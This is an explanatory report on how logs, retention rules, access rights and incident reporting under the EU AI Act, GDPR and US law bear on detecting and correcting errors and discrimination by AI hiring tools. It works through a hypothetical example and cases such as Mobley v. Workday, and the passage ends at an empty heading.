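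Janssen's information barrier has an equivalent in hiring. Suppose one agent may read applicants' requests for disability adjustments to arrange interviews, and another may score CVs. Each action is legitimate on its own, so a list of actions would not reveal whether information from the disability requests had reached the scoring agent. The log therefore has to trace where each piece of the scoring agent's input came from. Janssen acknowledges that even this would miss information that passes through a summary, or through a person who reads it on one screen and types it into another.

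The argument's logic is hard to fault, partly because it is nearly true by definition that a record can't establish a fact it omits on its own. But courts seldom rely on one record. A judge could get R-07's permissions from the IT department and hear from R-07 in person.

Courts can also draw inferences from a log that lacks the labels and relations. Janssen holds that such a log can raise a suspicion but not establish a finding. But a claimant in an American civil case usually has to show only that something is more likely than not. Two hundred confirmations in one second, with no CV open, would persuade most judges that nobody had reviewed the applications, even if the log did not label the review a sham.

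The practical advice still holds despite these objections. Permissions change, employees leave, and an IT department may not know two years later what R-07 was allowed to do in March 2028. Recording those permissions at the time takes almost no effort. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires such records, or that having them is enough to comply, since they could still be false or incomplete.

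For civil rights, the criterion's largest limit is that Janssen excludes fairness and non-discrimination because they concern patterns across many decisions. It therefore can't be used to determine what an employer should record to prove or disprove disparate impact. The criterion is also untested. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first will get a plain action log, the second will also get information about where data came from, and the third will get the legal labels as well. If the first panel answers the relational questions as well as the third, the criterion is wrong or trivial.

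### What logging costs

Storage is cheap for a hiring tool that reads text. With one 5-kilobyte entry per applicant, a log of 10,000 applicants a year would take up 50 megabytes, and their CVs might add 3 gigabytes. Agent transcripts of 2 megabytes each would add up to 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Video interviews need far more space, and 10,000 recordings of 500 megabytes each would fill 5 terabytes. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can also slow a system down and make it more complex. Staff time is probably the greater expense, because someone has to design the log, check that it works and read it.

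Personal data is a harder problem, because a log that copies every CV creates a second collection of names, addresses and career histories that someone could steal. The risk is greater with language-model logs, since a single prompt may contain notes about several applicants. The entry above stores a link to the CV and the CV's hash instead of a copy. The employer can then protect the CVs separately, and anyone with access to both the log and the CVs can confirm that a CV is the one the system read.

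This arrangement also eases a conflict between append-only storage and data protection law, which sometimes entitles people to have their data erased. The employer can delete the CV without breaking the chain, but then nobody can check what the system misread. Extracted facts such as "No job listed, 2019–2024" are also personal data, so they would have to be stored outside the chain too.

Hashing data does not always anonymise it. A century has about 36,500 dates, so anyone can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches a hashed date of birth. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the employer keeps that number secret.

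The log also records recruiters' activity. The entry shows that R-07 spent nine seconds on an applicant, and a year of such entries would show in detail how R-07 spends the working day. Using a code instead of a name protects the recruiter's privacy a little, though in a team of two the manager will know who it is. According to Finn's summary, the ISO/IEC draft calls for user IDs only where privacy permits. But for remote biometric identification, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified each match.

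An employer could show managers only team totals and release individual log entries when someone investigates a complaint. But checking whether a recruiter favours one group of applicants requires seeing that recruiter's decisions, so an analyst outside the recruiting department would need access to them.

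## Can logs reveal discrimination, and who gets to see them?

A log can reveal a gap between two groups of applicants only if someone adds data on which group each applicant belongs to, which most logs lack. A court then needs an explanation for the gap before it can call it unlawful. Obtaining the records is often harder than analyzing them. Job seekers sued the software company Workday over its hiring tools in February 2023. Workday says the data the plaintiffs have since obtained do not include applicants' ages, although age discrimination is one of their main claims.

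### The gap before and after review

In the hiring example, the system advanced 3,100 of 7,000 applicants from group A and 900 of 3,000 from group B. The adverse-impact ratio is 0.68, well below the 0.8 used as a warning threshold in US practice. To reach 0.8, the system would have had to advance another 163 people from group B.

If the log also records overrides, the employer can repeat the calculation after review. Suppose the recruiter made 510 overrides, 410 favouring group A and 100 favouring group B.

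| | Group A | Group B | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's recommendations | 3,100 (44.3%) | 900 (30.0%) | 0.68 |
| Recruiter's overrides | 410 | 100 | |
| After review | 3,510 (50.1%) | 1,000 (33.3%) | 0.66 |

Review has slightly widened the relative gap. But the ratio is a crude check on the recruiter, because the system's 4,000 recommendations to advance far outnumber the 510 overrides. If 15 of the overrides for group A had gone to group B instead, review would have left the ratio unchanged.

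Override rates for each group are more informative. The recruiter changed 10.5% of the recommended rejections in group A and 4.8% of those in group B. A recruiter who changed 8.5% in both groups would have raised the ratio to 0.73. The difference in override rates doesn't prove favouritism, since a careful recruiter would reinstate more people from group A if the system had wrongly rejected more of them. Someone has to reread a sample of files from both groups to find out whether it did.

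### When a gap could be chance

A smaller employer with 100 applicants and the same selection rates would advance 31 of 70 people from group A and 9 of 30 from group B. The ratio is again 0.68, but with so few people it could easily be luck. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)]

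Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two selection rates, *p* is the overall rate (40%), and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants. For the small employer, *z* is about 1.3, below the value of about 2 that statisticians usually want before they rule out chance. A process that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. For the full 10,000 applicants, *z* is 13.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

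At these selection rates, the gap becomes statistically significant only once an employer has about 215 applicants. With 10,000 applicants, even a gap of 2.1 percentage points is significant, although the ratio would be about 0.95 and few people would worry about it. An investigator therefore needs both the ratio and the significance test.

### Two jobs with no gap

Combining different jobs can create a gap that exists in neither of them. Suppose the 10,000 people applied for two kinds of work.

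| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 2,550 of 4,250 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| Office jobs | 550 of 2,750 (20%) | 450 of 2,250 (20%) |
| Total | 3,100 of 7,000 (44.3%) | 900 of 3,000 (30.0%) |

The system advances both groups at the same rate for each kind of job. The overall ratio is 0.68 only because most of group B applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get. (This could still point to a problem elsewhere, for instance if the employer advertised the warehouse jobs mainly to group A.)

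So the log has to record which job each person applied for. But an employer can abuse the distinction between jobs by insisting on a separate test for every vacancy. If each vacancy has 20 applicants, these tests will almost never show a significant gap. Statisticians avoid this problem by comparing applicants only with others who wanted the same job, then pooling the results across jobs.

### What the counts leave out

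No log would contain the example's figure of 600 wrong rejections, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer can use its log to compare selection rates, but comparing error rates requires people to reassess rejected applicants.

Logs also omit people who never submitted an application. Suppose 500 blind people give up on an online form because their screen-reading software can't handle it, and another 50 manage to finish it. The log shows only those 50, and the system may treat them well. The US Supreme Court recognised a version of this problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), when it noted that minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards could discourage people from applying. Recording abandoned forms would help, but it would not reveal the people who never started one.

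A real gap in selection rates may be lawful if the employer can justify the practice that caused it, such as requiring drivers to hold a licence. The log can help by showing which requirement produced the gap. An employer with equal selection rates may still have discriminated, for example if a recruiter rejected one applicant because of her religion.

### Sensitive data in Europe

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the AI Act uses the same categories. Disability counts as health data. Age and sex are not special categories, so an employer can usually check for a gap between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

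The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to look for bias. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this permission with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems. It did so because, according to the preamble, deployers can cause bias too. Lawmakers postponed the main duties to December 2027 but not Article 4a, so companies can already use it to prepare.

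The employer may use the data only if it needs them to detect or correct bias and has no adequate substitute, such as synthetic or anonymised data. It must replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, control and document who has access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

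These rules protect applicants from an employer that collects data on their religion for one purpose and uses it for another. They also make some useful checks harder. An employer could not send its provider a list of applicants' religions, although it could probably send totals that identify nobody. If the employer deletes the list after fixing a bias, an applicant who sues a year later may find only the employer's totals and have no way to check them.

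The bigger gap in Article 4a is that it expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias. Providers must examine their data for bias, but they don't necessarily see what recruiters do with the scores. In the hiring example, the employer holds the only record of the 510 overrides and can legally choose never to sort them by group.

Applicants don't have to reveal anything either. If the people who most expect discrimination are the least willing to answer, the employer will undercount them.

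### Guessing race from a surname

American employers often invite applicants to state their race and sex. Federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking, with mortgages the main exception, so analysts estimate these traits instead. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and from where the applicant lives.

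Here is the calculation with invented figures and only two groups. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's district is home to 2% of the state's Black residents and 0.5% of its white residents. The analyst multiplies 60% by 2% to get 1.2%, and 40% by 0.5% to get 0.2%. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2% divided by the total of 1.4%, or about 86%.

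That is a poor basis for labelling an individual, since it would mislabel about one such person in seven. Analysts usually add up the probabilities over thousands of applicants instead, so that this one counts as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one. The result can still be wrong. For example, Black residents of mostly white districts are given a low probability of being Black. If they also have higher incomes than other Black applicants, the estimated gap in lending may be too large.

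Surnames reveal almost nothing about disability, and estimating age requires other clues, such as the year someone graduated. In Europe, inferring sensitive traits from other data would not avoid the restrictions on sensitive data, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that they can also cover data that indirectly reveal such traits.

### How long records last

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different rule. Each EU country sets its own time limits for discrimination claims.

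| Where | Minimum period for keeping records | Time to bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant in Ireland | 6 months | 6 months, or up to 12 with good reason |
| Job applicant in France | 6 months | 5 years from discovering the discrimination |
| Employer in Colorado | 3 years | 300 days to complain to the state agency |
| Employer in California | 4 years | 3 years to complain to the state agency, then a year to sue |
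| Employer under US federal law | 1 year | 180 or 300 days to complain, depending on the state |
| Lender under US federal law | 25 months | 5 years |

A French applicant who discovers a problem in the second year could have plenty of time to sue and no log to rely on. In California the four-year period comes from employment rules that took effect in October 2025, and it expressly covers data from automated decision systems. An employer there must still have the record when an applicant complains at the last moment, though the record could disappear before a later lawsuit if the employer did not know about the complaint. (American employers generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit or learn of a formal charge.)

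Colorado's three-year retention period is much longer than its 300-day limit, but it is less clear what the records must contain. The statute requires "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and gives as examples version numbers, lists of software changes and notes on changes made to reduce risks. It doesn't mention scores or overrides. An employer would struggle to prove that it gave a person the right notice without keeping some record of that person's case, but it might keep the letter and delete the score. A separate 2023 state law on employment records requires employers to keep many hiring documents for five years.

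Short retention also makes patterns harder to find, especially at small employers. At 100 applicants a year, the employer described above needs more than two years of records to reach the 215 applicants that would make its gap statistically significant. Six months of logs would cover about 50 of its applicants, compared with 5,000 at the larger employer.

Longer retention can conflict with European data protection law, which requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and a rejected applicant may not want a firm to hold a failed application for five years. A firm could delete the CV earlier and keep the score, decision and group under a code. This would preserve most of the evidence of a pattern of discrimination, but not the evidence that a date on the CV was misread.

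### Who can demand records in Europe

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act, have the widest access. They can ask a provider for its technical documents and the logs it controls. The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company or corporate group developed both. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data needed for an investigation, which could stop the company from deleting logs when the six-month period ends.

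Under the amendments, if a language-model company sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office will generally supervise that company, while a national authority supervises the unrelated employer that uses the tool. An investigator who wants to know whether the model or the recruiter caused a gap may have to obtain records through both regulators.

Equality bodies are public agencies that help people challenge discrimination. Article 77 originally let them request AI Act documents directly from companies. Since July 2026, they must send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents or, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific deadline.

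The detour can help, because the authority may already have the documents and will probably understand them better than a small equality body would. But it also takes time, and a log may be kept for only six months. Suppose a rejected applicant contacts the equality body after three months, the body needs two months to assess the complaint, and the authority takes another six weeks. The employer could lawfully have deleted the log two weeks before the request arrived.

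Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly, so the effect of Article 77 will vary by country. The article covers only documents made or kept under the AI Act, and a hiring tool that is exempt because it went on sale before December 2027 may have none. Where the documents are not enough, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The test could use pairs of invented applicants who differ in only one trait, so it would not need anyone's sensitive data.

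### What an affected person can get

Under the GDPR, applicants can ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them. If a computer made the decision alone, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she lacked the money.

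The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. The agency could not refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret, since a regulator or court must be able to see the disputed information and weigh both sides' interests.

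The applicant with the misread dates could use this right of access to find the entry "No job listed, 2019–2024" and point out that it was false. But one person's data can't reveal a gap between groups. A trade union could ask its members to request their files and then pool them, but it would need files from people who succeeded as well as those who failed.

Article 86 of the AI Act will provide another route. If a high-risk system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, that person is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR rule on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even when a person made the final choice. It doesn't entitle anyone to the log. Like the monitoring duties, it will probably apply to almost nothing until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

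In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court can count an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. The case concerned Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The Court also held that EU law did not entitle her to learn whether the company had hired someone else.

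In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so. Applicants can correct factual errors but not scores or predictions. An applicant whose record is missing a job could have it restored, but would then have to ask for human review to get a new decision.

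Logs could also determine who pays, because Colorado's statute requires courts to divide the fault in a state discrimination case between the developer and the deployer. In the hiring example, the ratio was already 0.68 before any recruiter acted, which would put much of the responsibility on the developer. Without a record of the original recommendations, the court would see only the final ratio of 0.66 and could not separate the developer's share of the fault from the deployer's.

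### Federal agencies step back

A US federal agency that investigates discrimination can demand an employer's records without first persuading a judge that the complaint is plausible. This power helped people who suspected that a system was biased but could not examine it. Since April 2025, the government has withdrawn most of this help in disparate-impact cases.

Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) explains that the executive order of 23 April 2025 against disparate-impact enforcement also directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to review their current cases, and the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. On 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

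Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules. The bureau argued that the statute never allowed such claims.

On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that the change also removed a provision on employment practices, though Title VI covers employment only in limited circumstances. The change matters more for services such as public benefits than for hiring, where applicants can still sue under Title VII. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI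 over disparate impact, so nobody else can enforce that rule when the government stops.

Supporters of the new policy argue that disparate-impact liability treats any imbalance as suspect and pushes employers to choose people by race to avoid lawsuits. That worry has some basis, since in the two-job example a careless investigator could accuse an employer with no gap in either job. But the law already lets employers explain such figures, and closing every case also drops the ones in which nobody could explain the gap.

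### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges in a lawsuit that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He alleges that some rejections came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers control whom they reject.

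The rejections alone prove little. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that average chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But one person's applications are not independent, because a CV that one employer finds weak will probably look weak to many others. The plaintiffs therefore need records of how the system treated comparable people.

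The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claim continue. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC later deleted that guidance.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The court replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

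To join, people had to have applied to an employer that used the relevant features, but most applicants don't know which employers did. The trade news site HR Dive reported that in July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled HiredScore, a product it had acquired after Mobley sued. Workday objected to showing applicants its general customer list. The court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* accepted that this could harm the company, and proposed that people type in the names of employers, which an administrator could then check against Workday's list. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) added that the list would not be "controlling" if the parties disagreed about whether a customer had used the features.

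The most important ruling on records came on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, an article by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for the law firm Duane Morris, describes how the court ruled on each kind of record.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice |
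| Customers' data on applicants | Refused | Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
| Workday's own workforce and contractor-compliance reports | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so the reports may show what it knew about disparities |
| Applicants' names | No ruling needed | The plaintiffs had conceded that they did not need them |

The plaintiffs were refused customers' data, yet some of the customers they had asked for data told them to get it from Workday. The judge encouraged both sides to solve the problem together.

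Workday could also tell the public that it tests for bias without having to disclose the test data. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction for this reason. The privilege has a fair argument in its favor, since a company that had to give its opponents every bad result might decide not to test. But privilege generally protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. A log that a company keeps to run its business should be much harder to withhold, and an opposing expert can calculate the ratio from it.

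The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

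Both points concern missing records, for which Workday isn't solely responsible. Its customers hold much of the data, and the plaintiffs must prove their case. Earlier, the judge sharply criticised their lawyers in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, finding that they appeared to have done little to complete the necessary discovery. Even so, a log entry for each applicant would have quickly settled whether the AI had scored that person.

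Workday also argues that because employers configured three different features in their own ways, a court could only judge the features job by job. The two-job example supports analyzing jobs separately, but it doesn't show that the results can't then be combined. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most applications fail everywhere. A useful comparison would measure whether older applicants fell further behind younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others, which requires knowing applicants' ages.

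The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Plaintiffs in a Minnesota case have obtained far more. The families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to deny care after hospital stays, overriding doctors' decisions. Both had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US health programme for older people. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs claim that the denials broke the terms of the patients' insurance, so they don't have to show that outcomes differed between groups.

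On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could seek documents on how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth also had to identify the people who designed the program.

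UnitedHealth asked for another 30 days to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade, and the judge gave it until 29 April, Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May both sides asked for more time, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for discovery and class certification.

Corporate structure probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. A UnitedHealth subsidiary developed nH Predict and UnitedHealth's insurance business used it, so one group of companies held both the design documents and the patients' files. Workday sells to more than 11,500 organisations, each with its own applicants and settings. Most employers buy their hiring tools from an outside company, so a rejected applicant who sues is more likely to face Mobley's problem, where one company controls the scoring model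 and another makes the hiring decisions.

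## Do error reports and appeals lead to corrections?

Applicants who cannot get a company's records can still ask it to reconsider a decision, and recruiters can report faults they find. Such reports do correct individual decisions. When Medicare Advantage insurers refused to approve care in 2024, Americans appealed fewer than one refusal in eight but won about four in five of those appeals. Winning an appeal seldom changes the system behind the refusal, however. In Australia, people won tribunal cases against an automated debt scheme for more than two and a half years before the government stopped it.

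### Nine corrections out of 360

In the hiring example, the recruiter's review left 360 qualified applicants rejected. If 5% of them appeal, the employer receives 18 appeals. If half succeed, the employer corrects nine mistakes and 351 qualified applicants stay rejected. A 5% appeal rate isn't especially pessimistic, since ProPublica reported that Cigna, the insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, had expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

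The employer will also get appeals from people it was right to reject. There are 5,130 of them after review, and if 5% appeal, they add about 256 files. Whoever handles the appeals has to find 18 mistaken rejections among about 274 files, in much the same way as the first reviewer did.

Doubling the appeal rate or handling every appeal perfectly would correct 18 mistakes instead of nine. Doing both would correct 36, a tenth of all the mistakes.

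The employer can gain far more by looking for the cause of each mistake. Suppose that 120 of the 360 applicants lost out because the system misread their employment dates. Each has a 2.5% chance of appealing and winning, so the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.975<sup>120</sup> ≈ 95%.

If the employer only reopens the files of people who appeal, it will correct about three of the 120. If it asks why the first successful appellant's dates were wrong and rechecks everyone else, it can correct all 120. (This assumes that applicants decide independently whether to appeal. For a fault that affects only 20 people, the chance of a successful appeal falls to about 40%.)

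### Who has to act, and by when

European law provides several routes for a report, each with its own deadline.

| Report | Who must act | Deadline | What the person reporting learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant asks for a correction under the GDPR | Employer | One month, or up to three for complex requests | What the employer did, or why it refused |
| Recruiter reports a breach of the law internally | Employer with at least 50 workers | Seven days to acknowledge, then three months to give feedback | What the employer has done or plans to do |
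| Employer identifies a serious incident | Employer, which tells the provider and then the authorities | Immediately | No reply guaranteed by the AI Act |
| Provider identifies a serious incident | Provider, which tells the authority | At most 15 days, and less for some incidents | The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
| Anyone complains of a breach of the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | None in the Act | Depends on the authority's procedures |

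The AI Act doesn't give applicants a right to appeal to the employer. It does require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that they are subject to the system (Article 26(11), in the European Commission's *Article 26* text). An applicant who finds a misread date can have it corrected under the GDPR, but the employer doesn't have to reconsider the rejection unless the decision was solely automated or national law requires it. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a firmer procedure for correcting credit and tenant-screening reports. The agency that compiled the report must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days and tell the person the result, though the lender or landlord doesn't have to change its decision.

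A recruiter who notices the misread dates has no special procedure for reporting them under the AI Act either. But Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the tool, which it can hardly do without hearing from the people who use it.

Recruiters who report a breach of the Act get stronger protection, because Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to such reports. The directive forbids retaliation, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including job applicants who learn of one during recruitment. It does not cover tenants, benefit claimants, or a recruiter whose only complaint is that the tool works poorly.

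#### From the employer to the provider

Article 26(5) gives deployers two further duties. If an employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

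An employer may therefore have to suspend a tool before anyone has shown that it broke the law. But what counts as a "risk" is open to argument, and employers have a reason not to find one, because suspending a hiring tool means they have to screen applicants by hand.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under Article 26(5), police forces don't have to give providers sensitive operational data, so a provider may hear little about false face matches.

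#### From the provider to the authority

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

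The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A provider that finds the date-reading fault can still repair it the same day if it tells the authority first. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would also be wise.

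After a report about fundamental rights, the authority must inform the Commission and the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to inform the rejected applicants or the recruiter whose report started the process.

Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, providers that build a hiring tool on their own language model generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead. The AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an Irish provider's tool rejected applicants in France, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority.

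#### From anyone to the authority

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. It doesn't have to decide the individual case, and the article provides no compensation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page pairs the article with a recital about existing remedies under EU and national law, and a rejected applicant will usually need one of those.

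Unlike a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act, a GDPR complaint lets people take the data protection authority to court if it doesn't tell them about the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. Article 85 also covers only infringements of the AI Act. An applicant whose dates the system misread knows that the result was wrong, but may not know which duty, if any, the provider or employer breached.

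### When discrimination counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". The definition requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious, but it doesn't apply that word to breaches of rights. Under the Commission's draft, however, providers would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes this to exclude one-off and minor breaches.

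The draft gives three main examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. It also includes a loan model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority areas, and a tool that infers people's genetic conditions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their insurance premiums.

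Under the draft, harm can still be attributed indirectly to an AI system when a person is involved in the decision. One example is an employer that considers only applicants who passed a discriminatory first check. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. If a hiring tool treated two groups of applicants alike and a recruiter's overrides created a gap between them, the provider would probably not have to report it.

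The Commission justifies the large-scale limit by saying that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is a sensible concern for an office with few staff, but a provider often can't tell how many people a fault affected until it has investigated. Suppose the hiring tool marks down one woman because she attended a women's college. The case looks like a one-off, but the tool applies the same model to everyone, so it has probably marked down other women for the same reason.

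The adverse-impact ratio of 0.68 in the example is harder to classify. The gap could be lawful, so the provider has to judge whether its customer broke discrimination law. A provider that would rather not report can delay that judgment for a long time. The 15 days also start only when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, and an employer that never compares the groups won't know about a gap between them.

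The 600 wrong rejections would not count merely because they were wrong. If the misread dates affected every group equally, nobody would have a discrimination claim. A lawyer could argue that misreading hundreds of CVs breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which protects the right to data protection, but the draft doesn't discuss that case.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires some banks, insurers and makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require them to report technical failures or physical harm. For example, a diagnostic tool's failure to detect tumours falls under the medical device rules, but if the tool misses them mainly in one ethnic group, the provider may also have to report it under the AI Act.

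#### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, and its proposal to amend the Act listed the guidance as under preparation (European Commission). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that already reflects the July 2026 amendments, still lists the guidance as a draft. No final version seems to have appeared since. Several of the draft's lists end in placeholders, and its paragraph on when to contact the bodies that certify products breaks off after "if:". Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published its own guide for providers, which explains Article 73 paragraph by paragraph.

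Latvijas Banka says incident reporting for Annex III systems starts on 2 December 2027. That is probably right in practice, although Article 73 still formally applies from 2 August 2026.

### The provider's monitoring plan

A provider that waits for serious incidents will learn about its system's faults late. Article 72 therefore requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, using data from deployers and checking that the system still complies with the Act. They must base the monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

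This should let providers see patterns that their customers can't. If 200 employers use the tool and each passes on one complaint a year about misread dates, the provider receives 200 reports of what looks to each employer like an isolated mistake. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant", so a provider would do better to ask for complaint counts in its contracts.

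The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin. The European Union said it made this change to let providers tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. A tool that ranks job applicants and one that reads X-rays do need different plans, but without a common format, a regulator will find it harder to compare two providers' results. A provider could also write a plan that measures response times and crashes but not selection rates.

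A useful plan for the hiring tool would specify what to measure, how often, and which results trigger an investigation. For example, the provider could compare selection and override rates each month. It could look into any customer whose adverse-impact ratio fell below 0.8, any jump in career gaps after an update, and any fault that three customers reported. Article 72 doesn't require these particular triggers.

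### Who wins appeals against American health insurers

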